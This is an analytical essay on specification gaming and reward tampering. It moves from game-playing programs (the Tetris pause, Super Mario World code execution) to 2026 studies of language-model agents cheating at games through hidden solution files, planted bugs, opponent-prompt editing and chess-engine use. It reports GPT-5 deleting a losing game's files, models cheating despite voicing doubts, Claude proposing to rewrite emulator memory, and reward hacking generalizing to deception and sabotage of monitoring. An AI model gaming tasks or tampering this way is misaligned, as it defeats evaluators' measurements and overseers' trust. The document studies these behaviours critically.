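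Another bug let the screen scroll a little without Mario getting anywhere, which the program counted as progress. This and counters that always rise kept him jumping against a wall in a dead end until time ran out. Murphy solved the problem when he found an error in how his program weighted its objectives.

Losing a life often lowered the learned objective only slightly. At the start of World 1-3, Mario jumped into a small pit. Murphy thinks the program rated this as the best available future, since lives were not part of its objective and Mario lost only one screen of progress. In *Bubble Bobble*, a game about two dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, the program wasted its early lives because dying looked like a fast way to reach the corner where the player reappears. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of programs that met an objective in an unintended way, describes this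 as dying deliberately to teleport. The deaths were deliberate only in the sense that the search selected button sequences that led to them.

On its last life in *Bubble Bobble*, the program played carefully, at one point pausing the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it searched possible futures until it found a good one. It then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suspects that the program still counted a paused game as modest progress, because values such as the position in the music kept increasing.

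In *Tetris*, the player fits falling pieces together into complete lines. The program completed none. Placing a piece earns a few points, which probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed it. The pause button works as intended, so this neither exploited a bug nor changed the game's code. The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed the same button, Start, to get through the menus at the beginning of his recording.

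*Specification Gaming Examples* also lists a case from a video Murphy made the following year. When the program was about to lose an ice hockey game, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear and forced a draw.

Murphy's program read the console's memory and rewound the emulator, but its output was a list of button presses. An emulator plays the same list back identically every time, so all these exploits work through the controller. Murphy's program and Masterjun both relied on saving and restoring the game's state. Masterjun knew what the bytes meant to the processor and could plan backwards from the instruction the run needed, while Murphy's program could only test whether certain bytes went up.

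### From speedrunning to AI safety

No trained agent is known to have achieved arbitrary code execution through a controller. Murphy's program didn't achieve it either, and it wasn't a trained agent in the usual sense, because it ran a new search for each stretch of play.

One trained agent in *Specification Gaming Examples* comes closer to rewriting memory through button presses alone. It played *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about collecting treasure, and found a specific sequence of actions that let it stay in the treasure room and collect unlimited points instead of moving on to the next level. The agent exploited a bug, as in Q\*bert, but supplied no program of its own. Demonstrations of arbitrary code execution still come from people. In July 2026, *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026) presented a tool-assisted one for *Super Mario World* that lasts 2 hours and 42 minutes.

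Researchers in AI safety have nevertheless used the game as an example for years. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues label the example "partially real" in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The bug exists, and a capable agent could potentially use it to maximise its score directly. They cite Masterjun for the bug and credit the idea about agents to Amodei and colleagues, whose *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also cites Masterjun and says an agent could "theoretically" program a higher score for itself.

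Both papers use the example to illustrate reward tampering. The boat in *CoastRunners* earned its points under the game's rules, but an agent that wrote a new number into the score would be rewarded for something that never happened in the game. Everitt and colleagues argue that since people can see how such an exploit produces reward, an advanced learning system could in principle find it too. They add that the agents of the time were mostly not capable of serious tampering.

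The exploit players have carried out differs slightly from the hypothetical one in the papers. Players skipped to the credits, which adds no points, so an agent trained on the score would need a different program that writes to the score. Once the processor is running the player's instructions, this should be no harder than changing the game mode.

If the scorer runs outside the emulated console, as in the Atari setup, code inside the game could change the number the scorer reads, but it could not change the scorer itself unless the emulator also had a security hole.

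In 2015, Cecil and colleagues crossed a comparable boundary between real machines. They put the Game Boy game *Pokémon Red* into an adapter that lets a Super Nintendo run Game Boy cartridges. By swapping Pokémon and throwing away items in the game's menus, they wrote a small program into memory. They then used the adapter's documented commands to access the Super Nintendo's memory, where they ran their own chat program. But the attack began with resetting the console halfway through a save, which an agent limited to the controller's buttons could not do.

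### How likely is a lucky sequence?

A Super Nintendo controller has 12 buttons, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations for every frame. If an exploit needs one exact sequence lasting ten frames, or a sixth of a second, an agent that presses buttons at random has a 1 in 4,096¹⁰ chance of producing it on each try, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁶. At a billion tries a second, going through every sequence once would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

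Random input seems even less likely to produce the final five frames of Masterjun's 2014 run, which consist of 40 bytes, or 320 bits, from four controllers. If every bit mattered, the chance would be about 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁶, even with every object already in place.

These figures assume that only one sequence works, but players have found several quite different routes. They later discovered a bug that changes the game mode directly, without code execution, according to TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO*. A single route also allows some variation. In *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE*, one step works in any of about nine consecutive frames. One shell can end up in any of four positions out of 256, and another anywhere within a range of 16 pixels.

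Even with a trillion solutions, the chance is still only about 1 in 10²⁴ if each one is an exact sequence of ten frames. Routes that store the program in the positions of objects need far fewer attempts, because it doesn't matter how the objects got there. The positions of the four shells must match four exact bytes, so if they were random, one attempt in 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, would succeed. A computer could make that many attempts, but this assumes that the rest of the setup is already in place, including the power-up number of 21, a Yoshi parked at an exact pixel and the right buttons held down on other controllers.

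The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing from a near miss. If it received some reward for each correct frame, it could work out the ten frames one at a time, in at most 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 tries. Bugs that give a reward early are therefore much easier to find. In Q\*bert, the score rose as soon as the agent triggered the bug. *Super Mario World* gives no points for leaving a shell at position 152, so an agent trained on the score would have no reason to prefer nine correct steps to none. A mistake can also crash the game.

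Agents can also reuse a human player's inputs instead of pressing buttons at random. Murphy's recording for *Super Mario Bros.* was 4,000 frames long, so it yielded at most 400 different ten-frame sequences, compared with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible with eight buttons. Using the recording made the search manageable, but it also made strange inputs less likely, and arbitrary code execution depends on those. The harness can also rule out such inputs altogether. For example, Masterjun's last five frames each need different buttons, so an agent that chooses a new action only every fourth frame, as many Atari agents do, could not enter them.

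Understanding the code shortens the search far more than any of this. Masterjun's 2014 run records just 6,394 rerecords.

A language model could start with some of that understanding. Masterjun's public explanations go down to the individual instructions, and *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE* gives the steps with exact positions. A model trained on them would not have to discover the exploit.

Language models can also notice simpler bugs by themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) quotes Gemini 3.1 Pro playing a version of *Wordle* that padded short guesses with letters from the secret word. The model recognised the flaw and planned to exploit it using only ordinary guesses.

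To carry out the *Super Mario World* recipe, a model would still have to move objects to exact pixel positions and press buttons at the right moment. A harness that lets the model write a program to press the buttons would make the timing easier, and one with a tool for writing to memory would make the exploit unnecessary.

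## What do language-model agents do when they can reach the game's files?

A language model with a command line on the computer that runs a game can open the game's program, read files that the designers left accessible, or change the stored position. Two studies from 2026 gave models roughly this kind of access and counted how often they cheated, that is, tried to win or gain points in a way the designers had not intended. Neither study trained its models on the games.

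### Tic-tac-toe and chess with a paid hint

*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They adapted an earlier demonstration by Palisade Research in which a model hacks its environment to defeat a chess engine.

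Each model had a command line and played against a computer opponent. One game was chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The other was tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. The researchers wanted to know why models cheat. Because the models' developers do not let outsiders examine the networks, the researchers changed the conditions of the game and watched how the models' behaviour changed.

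The instructions for tic-tac-toe told the model to set a record by getting the highest score it could. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss lost 1. At any turn, the model could ask for a hint, which gave it an optimal move but deducted a fixed number of points. If a hint deducted 7 points, a win with one hint scored 10 − 7 = 3. If it deducted 11, the same win scored −1, as low as a loss without hints.

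The hint was included to give models a legitimate option against an unbeatable opponent. Without one, they could only cheat or lose. When Kroiz and colleagues removed the hint from tic-tac-toe, each model cheated either almost always or almost never, so the researchers learned little about how the models differed.

They also tried to give all models the same knowledge. They instructed every model to learn the game by reading its program, so each could notice the weaknesses. In tic-tac-toe, the model then lost a practice game to the strong opponent, which showed it how hard the official game would be. A chess game lasts long enough for a model to judge its opponent while playing.

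The researchers ran each model 20 times at each hint price. They stopped a run as soon as the model took a hint, and otherwise recorded whether it tried to cheat in the official game. Their main measure is the hint-hack ratio:

hint-hack ratio = runs with a hint / (runs with a hint + runs with cheating)

If a model takes a hint in 9 of 20 runs, cheats in 3 and does neither in 8, the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75. A lower ratio means the model cheated more often relative to taking a hint.

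### The price of honesty

The ratio fell roughly linearly as the price of a hint rose, for all three models in both games. The models mostly bought hints when the price was low and mostly cheated when it was high. At a price of 11, they almost never bought one. GPT-5 was the least inclined to cheat, followed by o3 and then Gemini 3 Pro, in both tic-tac-toe and chess.

Kroiz and colleagues describe this as a cost-benefit analysis, but points alone cannot explain it. A win by cheating earns the full 10 points, so a model that cared only about points and expected to get away with cheating would cheat even when a hint reduced its score by only 1 point. The researchers mention an implicit bias against cheating as a possible reason for choosing the hint instead, but they do not claim to have found the cause.

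Three weaker models (o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS) often requested hints even when a hint deducted 11 points and so could not improve their score. The researchers took this as a sign that these models did not follow the point system well enough for their choices to be informative.

With 20 runs per price, any single ratio is imprecise. If the true ratio is 0.5 and every run ends in a hint or in cheating, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11, so a measured ratio of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be surprising. Runs that end in neither make the sample smaller. The trend across many prices is better evidence than any single ratio, and so is the fact that the models rank in the same order in two games.

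Another problem with the tic-tac-toe hint is that it may not have been able to help. Kroiz and colleagues state that the first player can always win on this board, and GPT-5's reasoning summaries describe the model as the second player, so no number of hints could have won the game against an optimal opponent. The models could not discover this by trying, because each run ended at the first hint. The effect of the hint's price still stands, since it depends on what the models expected a hint to do. But hints were a less useful legitimate option than they appeared, and a model that worked this out would have had less reason to request one. One of GPT-5's summaries mentions that a hint could not change which player went first.

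### Losing the practice game

The researchers also let o3 and GPT-5 win the practice game against a weak opponent before they faced the strong one in the official game. Both models then cheated less than they did after losing the practice game. They also bought far fewer hints, presumably because they thought they could win without help.

This result shows a weakness in the hint-hack ratio, which can fall because a model cheats more, takes fewer hints, or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 10 hints and cheats 5 times after losing the practice game, but takes 1 hint and cheats twice after winning it. The model cheats less after winning, but the ratio still falls from 0.67 to 0.33, as if the model had become more dishonest. The same problem affects the results on price.

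When the researchers only told the model in the prompt that it had lost a practice game, instead of letting it play and lose one, the effect of the loss mostly disappeared for o3 and became weaker for GPT-5.

### A failed look at the opponent's code

In many runs, o3 read the game's program as instructed and then tried to read its opponent's code. This always failed because the researchers had compiled that code into a form that o3 could not read as text. o3 cheated more often in the runs where it tried this.

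To find out whether the attempt contributed to the cheating, Kroiz and colleagues used resampling. They took a finished run and let the model continue afresh 20 times from just before a given action and 20 times from just after it. The importance of action Aᵢ is the difference between the two averages:

importance of Aᵢ = E[m | x, A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | x, A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

Here x is the prompt, A₀ to Aᵢ are the actions so far, and m is the outcome, in this case the hint-hack ratio. A strongly negative value means the action made cheating more likely.

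The researchers applied this to four o3 runs. In both runs that ended in cheating, the most important action was the failed attempt to inspect the code. In the two that ended with a hint, the decisive action was going on to the practice game instead. In one of those two, the ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over the next few actions.

The failed attempt gave o3 no useful information, so new knowledge of the code cannot explain why it cheated more afterwards. Kroiz and colleagues call their evidence moderate and leave the explanation open. They point out that an action includes the reasoning that comes with it. Before one attempt, according to o3's summary, it wanted to avoid hints to maximise its score, and that thought may have mattered more than the attempt.

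GPT-5 showed no such pattern. In one of its runs, the method identified a single decisive action, but GPT-5 did not repeat it in 20 new tries from the same point. A high importance score can therefore reflect a rare accident.

### Did GPT-5 alter the game?

Kroiz and colleagues closely examined two runs in which GPT-5 cheated through game-external actions. In one, it obtained moves from the hint program without paying, which left the board and the game's files unchanged. In the other, it reached a lost position and deleted the game's files to try to start over. GPT-5's summaries also discuss state editing, specifically changing the stored board to show a win. The researchers count all forms of cheating together, so their rates do not separate cases where models altered the game from cases where they only took information from it.

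GPT-5 often recognised that its plans were questionable. The researchers restarted one run 200 times from just after the lost practice game, and GPT-5 cheated in 43 of them. They published ten summaries in which it expressed concern but cheated anyway. One reads, "It feels like cheating, even though the instructions don't directly forbid it". In a few others, GPT-5 suspected that finding the weakness was the real puzzle.

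GPT-5 did not cheat measurably less in runs where it voiced a concern. The hint-hack ratio was 10.6 per cent lower in those runs, and a lower ratio indicates more cheating. But a model that has thought of a way to cheat is more likely both to worry about it and to do it. Among runs in which GPT-5 had considered an exploit, the ratio was 2.9 per cent higher when it voiced a concern. Neither difference was statistically significant, and all the runs shared a single starting point.

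### Planted opportunities in 21 games

Three models and two games are a narrow basis for judging how common such cheating is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the source of the earlier *Wordle* example, tested 12 models on 21 text games. Its test suite, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, appeared in May 2026 and extends TextArena, an existing collection of games.

The researchers planted known opportunities for cheating, or hacks, in each game and had software record when a model used one. The software identifies a hack from the model's action and the observation that preceded it, so no person or second model has to judge whether a run looks like cheating.

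The models explored a simulated file system, not the computer that ran the game, using commands for listing, reading, moving and writing files. The file system contained ordinary files and one or more planted ones. Each model played every game in five runs of three games, and its memory carried over between games within a run. A run counted as a hack if the model used a planted opportunity at least once.

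| Planted opportunity | What the model does | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | Exploits it through its moves | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Opponent's prompt, reading | Reads the opponent's secret instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Hidden solution | Reads a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Opponent's prompt, editing | Adds text to what the opponent receives | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

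Reading a hidden solution or the opponent's prompt gives an agent information but leaves the game unchanged. Editing the opponent's prompt alters the game from outside, because it changes the opponent's input in a way the rules do not provide for. Editing the prompt was by far the rarest hack. Seven of the 12 models never did it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for more than two thirds of the average rate. Without that model, the average would be 1.3 per cent.

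In three of the five games with a planted bug, the bug lets the model make a move that the rules forbid, so exploiting it changes the position. In the other two, the bug reveals information that the player should not have. In both cases, the model acts through the game's own moves, as the agent in *Q\*bert* did. None of the four types involves writing a winning position or a higher score directly, so the test suite does not measure whether models edit the game's state.

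The high rate for bugs may also include accidents. The rules of Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from peg to peg, forbid placing a larger disk on a smaller one, but the bug allows it. A model that forgets the rule would trigger the hack by mistake. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that weaker models may do this, which could help explain why GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 have bug rates of 40 and 36 per cent but never used any of the other three types of hack. Accidents don't explain every case, because published excerpts of several models' reasoning show them identifying the bug in the code and deciding to exploit it.

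### What made models cheat more or less

Averaged over all four types, hack rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models that hacked less were not always the weaker players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest hack rates, 9.5 per cent, and won 58.3 per cent of the games in which it did not hack, the highest share of any model. Gemma 4 had a similar hack rate but won only 39.6 per cent of such games.

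These rates come from small samples. For the bugs, each model had 25 runs, five in each of five games, so one run changes a model's rate by 4 percentage points.

In separate experiments with five of the models, the researchers made three games harder. They reduced the guesses in *Wordle* from six to two, increased the disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the game became harder. This agrees with the effect of losing a practice game in tic-tac-toe, although here the models cheated on hard games without losing one first.

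The researchers compared prompts that only asked the model to win, prompts that also told it to follow the rules, and prompts that forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Hack rates fell at each step for all five models, but some hacking remained even with the strictest prompt.

Promising a model rewards and threatening punishments, or telling it that another model would replace it if it lost, did not change hack rates much, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. In two-player games, describing the opponent as weak or strong also made little difference.

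Models cheated less when the opportunity was harder to find. In *Wordle*, the researchers tested six levels of difficulty, from a solution file whose location was in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other levels. Their behaviour at the easiest level is weak evidence of a tendency to cheat, because the prompt included the file's location.

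### Is hacking "addictive"?

The researchers also had three models play ten games of *Wordle* in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and repeated this 20 times per model. Models often played several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* calls hacking "addictive" and treats the repetition as a sign that the hacking was deliberate.

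Repeated hacks are unlikely to be accidental, but they do not show that one hack makes a model more inclined to cheat again. If models cheated in every game in half of all runs and never cheated in the other half, the overall hack rate would be 50 per cent and the rate after an earlier hack would be 100 per cent, even though no hack had caused another. Models may also repeat a hack simply because they remember where they found the solution and no longer have to search for it. They cheated more when the solution was easy to find.

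The wording of the *Wordle* prompt also matters. It told the model that it had access to the user's files, listed the commands, and added that running them would not use up a turn. It did not forbid reading other files. A model might open a file out of curiosity, or because it considers the files part of the game, and the software would still record a hack if the file held the answer. The counts reliably show what the models did, but not whether a model believed in each case that it was breaking a rule.

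### Proposals to rewrite *Pokémon Red*

The only case here that involves an emulator's memory comes from a hobby project. In *Claude tried to edit its own memory file to bypass a wall*, the developer, tamago, describes a harness that let Claude play *Pokémon Red* and kept a file of notes on which squares were passable.

Claude got stuck behind an invisible barrier in a forest. It argued that its notes were wrong about one square and proposed changing the file so that the square counted as passable. In another session a few days later, it suggested writing a new player position into the emulator's memory, which would have moved the character past the barrier.

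These proposals differ more than tamago acknowledges. Changing the notes would not have moved the barrier, and a player who thinks a map is wrong may reasonably want to correct it. The second proposal was full state editing, because it would have changed the character's position without walking it there.

According to tamago, a written rule against editing the notes usually worked, but was unreliable when Claude was stuck. The developer then moved the notes out of Claude's reach and removed every tool that could write to the emulator's memory. The proposals stopped, but this doesn't show that Claude had become less inclined to act on them, because it no longer could.

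This is one developer's account. The code is private, and the developer does not report how many sessions there were or how many included such a proposal. Claude suggested changing the emulator's memory but did not do it, so this is not an example of an agent rewriting a running game.

### Newer models at chess and Go

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent agents in September 2026 on ten kinds of task, including chess and Go. In the board games, the agent starts from a favourable position and has to beat another model. It can find out from a settings file how to reach a game engine, a program that calculates strong moves. Using this engine counts as cheating and is a game-external action, but it does not alter the board, so these results do not concern state editing either.

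| Agent | Chess and Go | Software engineering | Average of the nine categories other than board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 68% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 53% | 74% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 5% | 73% |
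| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 15% | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. It includes a score for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), which measures how much the agent's estimates shift, not a share of runs.

Some newer models still cheat at games, but how often they do so varies widely between models. The wording of the task can matter just as much. Phan and colleagues repeated a separate chess test by Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs, in which the prompt said that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 6 of 20. When the researchers changed one sentence to refer to chess ability with other players instead, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 3 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in none.

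No language model is likely to beat the best chess programs through its own play, so a model might have read the original sentence as permission to use an engine. Phan and colleagues argue that an obviously impossible task leaves an agent unsure what its user wants. The same doubt applies to the earlier study by Kroiz and colleagues, whose models had little chance of beating their opponents.

How often a model cheats at games depends heavily on the circumstances of the test. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt worked for some models but not others. With that reminder, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not use the engine in any chess game, but Muse Spark 1.3 used it in 20 per cent of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 86.7 per cent. Phan and colleagues usually ran each model in its own developer's harness. When they switched to a general one, GPT-6 Astra's rate of cheating in the board games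 rose from 25 to 57.5 per cent, while Kimi K3's fell from 30.6 to 13.9 per cent.

Agents may also suspect that a planted opportunity is bait, but across *CheatBench* this suspicion usually did not stop them from cheating. They cheated in 74.6 per cent of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3 per cent of the others. The difference does not show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that has found the planted opportunity is more likely to suspect a test and also more able to cheat.

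### Does cheating at games predict cheating elsewhere?

So far, there is little evidence that cheating at games predicts whether a model will cheat at other work. Even within games, a model's rate of one kind of hack is a poor guide to its rate of another. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of all 12 models for exploiting planted bugs and the highest for editing the opponent's prompt. O3 read the hidden solution in 29.1 per cent of runs but never read the opponent's prompt.

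A rough calculation from the published rates for all 12 models gives a correlation of 0.01 between hidden solutions and planted bugs, and 0.18 between hidden solutions and reading the opponent's prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that one rate predicts the other perfectly along a straight line, and 0 that it does not help at all. Small samples make real correlations look weaker than they are, but a strong general tendency to cheat should have produced higher values. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also concludes from its results that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

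The *CheatBench* results are consistent with this. Cheating at board games had a correlation of 0.44 with average cheating in the other nine categories and −0.27 with cheating in software engineering. With only nine agents, neither value differs clearly from zero. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly ever cheated at board games but read or copied a competitor's material in every run of an office-work test. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated the most, on average, in the other categories.

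In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended the method of TextArena from games to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies, read these files in 47.7 per cent of the tasks when the prompt gave no warning, but had read hidden solutions in only 7.2 per cent of TextArena runs. The game result would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour on the programming and command-line tasks, though the two settings differ in many ways, including how easy the files were to find.

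A general warning against hacking also affected the models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking rate fell from 34.5 to 15.9 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose to 59.8 per cent. The models' rankings also differ between coding tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models they had tested on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass contradictory tests only by cheating. GLM-5.2 cheated the least of the four there, but the most on Roth and colleagues' own tasks.

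These comparisons measure whether a model that cheats in one place also cheats in another. Other studies examine whether training a model to cheat at one task makes it behave worse at others. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, claims in its subtitle that hacking harmless tasks "generalizes to misaligned behavior" in language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found that when a model learned to reward hack, it also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks.

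How far the effects of such training spread seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After training on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models generalized the behavior to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

Training can thus spread a habit of cheating, even though a model's hack rate in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because the models in the game studies had no special training in cheating at those games and were responding to the particular files, prompts and tools they were given. What agents do to pass a test can also affect systems outside it. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat.

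## Where does playing end and tampering begin?

GPT-5 clearly tampered when it deleted the files of a game it was losing, and the boat in *CoastRunners* was clearly playing, since all it did was steer. Most documented cases fall somewhere in between. An action might count as play because the code allows it, the published rules allow it, the designer intended it, or the agent did it through the game's own controls. Each of these criteria misclassifies at least one case.

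### Whatever the code allows

By one criterion, an action is play if the software, as written, allows it. Speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, come closest to holding this view, because they often use bugs to skip parts of a game. In *Code is Law*, Hemmingsen (2020) defends them by treating a game's code as the physics of its world rather than its rules. A high jumper who invents a better technique uses gravity in a new way without breaking a rule. Likewise, a player who finds a way through a wall breaks no rule, because the code made the wall passable, whatever the programmers intended.

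The comparison also shows why the criterion fails. Nobody can break a law of physics, so nothing counts as tampering under a criterion based on code. When GPT-5 deleted the game's files, the computer carried out the command, so the code allowed that too. Considering only the game's own code does not help, because that code keeps running normally after another program has changed the score.

Cheat codes, secret inputs that give the player extra lives or powers, cause a further problem. Ricksand points out in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* that programmers put these codes into the game themselves, so using one would count as play, yet speedrunners seem to reject them in every kind of run. Hemmingsen accepts that a game's code determines only what is possible, and that runners need other rules about how a person may interact with that code.

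### Whatever the published rules allow

By one criterion, an action is play if the published rules permit it. These rules are what players receive in advance, such as a manual, tournament regulations or a language model's prompt. In a 1997 student tournament, one program followed the rules at every step but won in a way that had little to do with the game.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a tic-tac-toe competition that was the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. The game was five in a row on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used an evolved neural network that received the board as input and output the position of its next move. The entry was based on SANE, a method that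 had earlier produced networks for the board game Othello.

The network's output units used an exponential function so that they could specify very distant squares. A small change inside the network could therefore move the chosen square a long way. For example, an internal signal of 5 would give e⁵, or about 148, and 10 would give e¹⁰, or about 22,026.

An evolved network won many matches by immediately moving to an extremely distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Selection was based on winning, so neither it nor the network needed information about the opponents' memory.

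A rough calculation shows how one move could do this. A program that stores one byte for every square of a 22,026-by-22,026 board needs about 485 megabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer had in 1997. Storing only the occupied squares would have taken a few bytes for the same move, and the program could have kept playing.

Lehman and colleagues call these distant moves "non-existent", but every empty square on an infinite board is available, so the moves were legal. The opponent's crash counted as a loss. Under the published rules, the whole episode therefore counts as playing, although the winner never had to get five in a row. The account is first-hand, since Miikkulainen is a co-author, but it appeared about 20 years later and doesn't give the number of matches.

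### Whatever the designer intended

By this criterion, an action is play if the people who made the game meant players to be able to do it. That excludes the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert and a trick that Lehman and colleagues report from the development of *NERO*, a video game in which robots evolve during play. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls because of a bug in the software the game ran on.

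The criterion is harder to apply when designers intended each action but not the strategy as a whole. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the hero, Link, returns at one of several fixed places after he dies. Speedrunners let him die on purpose when that place is close to where they want to go next. As Ricksand notes, the designers meant death to work this way, so it is not a bug, but they hardly intended players to use it for travel. The boat in *CoastRunners* raises the same difficulty, since the designers wanted players to hit the targets.

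Excluding every unforeseen strategy would also exclude brilliant play. Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising solutions. One is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, astonishing Go experts. The other comes from a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say that they have no objective way to tell them apart. But the designers' aim does separate these two examples, because Move 37 helped AlphaGo win at Go, as its designers wanted, while turning the red block over left it unstacked.

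A criterion based on the programmers' intentions also fails to rule out cheat codes. The programmers of *Sonic the Hedgehog* included a code for choosing a level, so a player who enters it does what they intended. Speedrunners ban the code but allow bugs that carry Sonic from near the start of some levels to the end. Hemmingsen concludes that speedrunning is fundamentally about subverting the programmers' intentions, and that runners reject the codes because the programmers provided them.

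### Whatever passes through the controls

The last criterion counts an action as play if the agent performs it through the game's own controls. It is the easiest to apply because it requires only a record of the agent's outputs. But players of *Super Mario World* have used controllers alone to write a program into the console's memory and jump to the credits. This counts as play under the criterion, even though making the same changes to memory with another program would count as tampering.

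If tampering means changing a game's state by any means other than its controls, it includes access that researchers grant on purpose. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm for Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must explore for a long time before it finds any reward. The algorithm keeps an archive of situations it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. The quickest way to return is to load a saved copy of the emulator's state. Loading replaces the whole game state at once, which no joystick movement can do.

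Even so, it would be odd to call this tampering, because the agent had already reached each saved state by playing. Go-Explore also stores the steps that led there. If the game always responds to the same inputs in the same way, anyone can replay those steps from the beginning and get the same score. A score that someone writes directly into memory has no such steps behind it. In a second phase, the algorithm can make its solution work even when the game varies slightly. Researchers who need only a reliable final policy can therefore treat saved states as a training aid.

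A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), includes a version in which a trained policy plays its way back to a cell. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, much as speedrunners do with Link. As a result, it often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in ALE's version of the game then stopped it from advancing to the next level, so the researchers ended each episode at the first death.

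The researchers also changed how the environment computed the reward. When the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* passed 1 million, it rolled over, and ALE reported this as a reward of minus 1 million. After fixing this, the researchers could see that Go-Explore scored well above the human record of 1.2 million. If an agent had made this change to raise its own reward, that would have been reward tampering. The researchers were entitled to make it because the environment was theirs, and the new reward reported the points more accurately.

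### Two questions in one

The criteria conflict because they mix two questions. The first is whether the agent used the game's own controls. The second is whether the rules let a player change the values it changed in the way it changed them. The same change to a value can be allowed or forbidden depending on how it is made. Players of Q\*bert may raise their score by clearing the pyramid, but not by triggering an error after they have cleared it.

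The questions need two additions to fit all the cases. Reading secret information has to count along with changing the game's state, since some language models gained an advantage that way without altering anything. The rules also have to include whatever the people running the experiment permit, such as Go-Explore's use of saved states.

| Route | Effects the rules provide for | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
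| The game's own controls | Circling in *CoastRunners* and stepping back and forth on the grid; chasing bonuses in *Space Invaders* and *Alien*; AlphaGo's Move 37; deaths as shortcuts in *Bubble Bobble* and *Montezuma's Revenge*; the paused *Tetris* game; paid hints | Both Q\*bert tricks; the endless treasure room in *Montezuma's Revenge*; the bounce off an enemy's feet in *Super Mario Bros.*; the vanishing hockey player; robots climbing walls in *NERO*; code execution in *Super Mario World*; planted bugs in text games; the tic-tac-toe crash |
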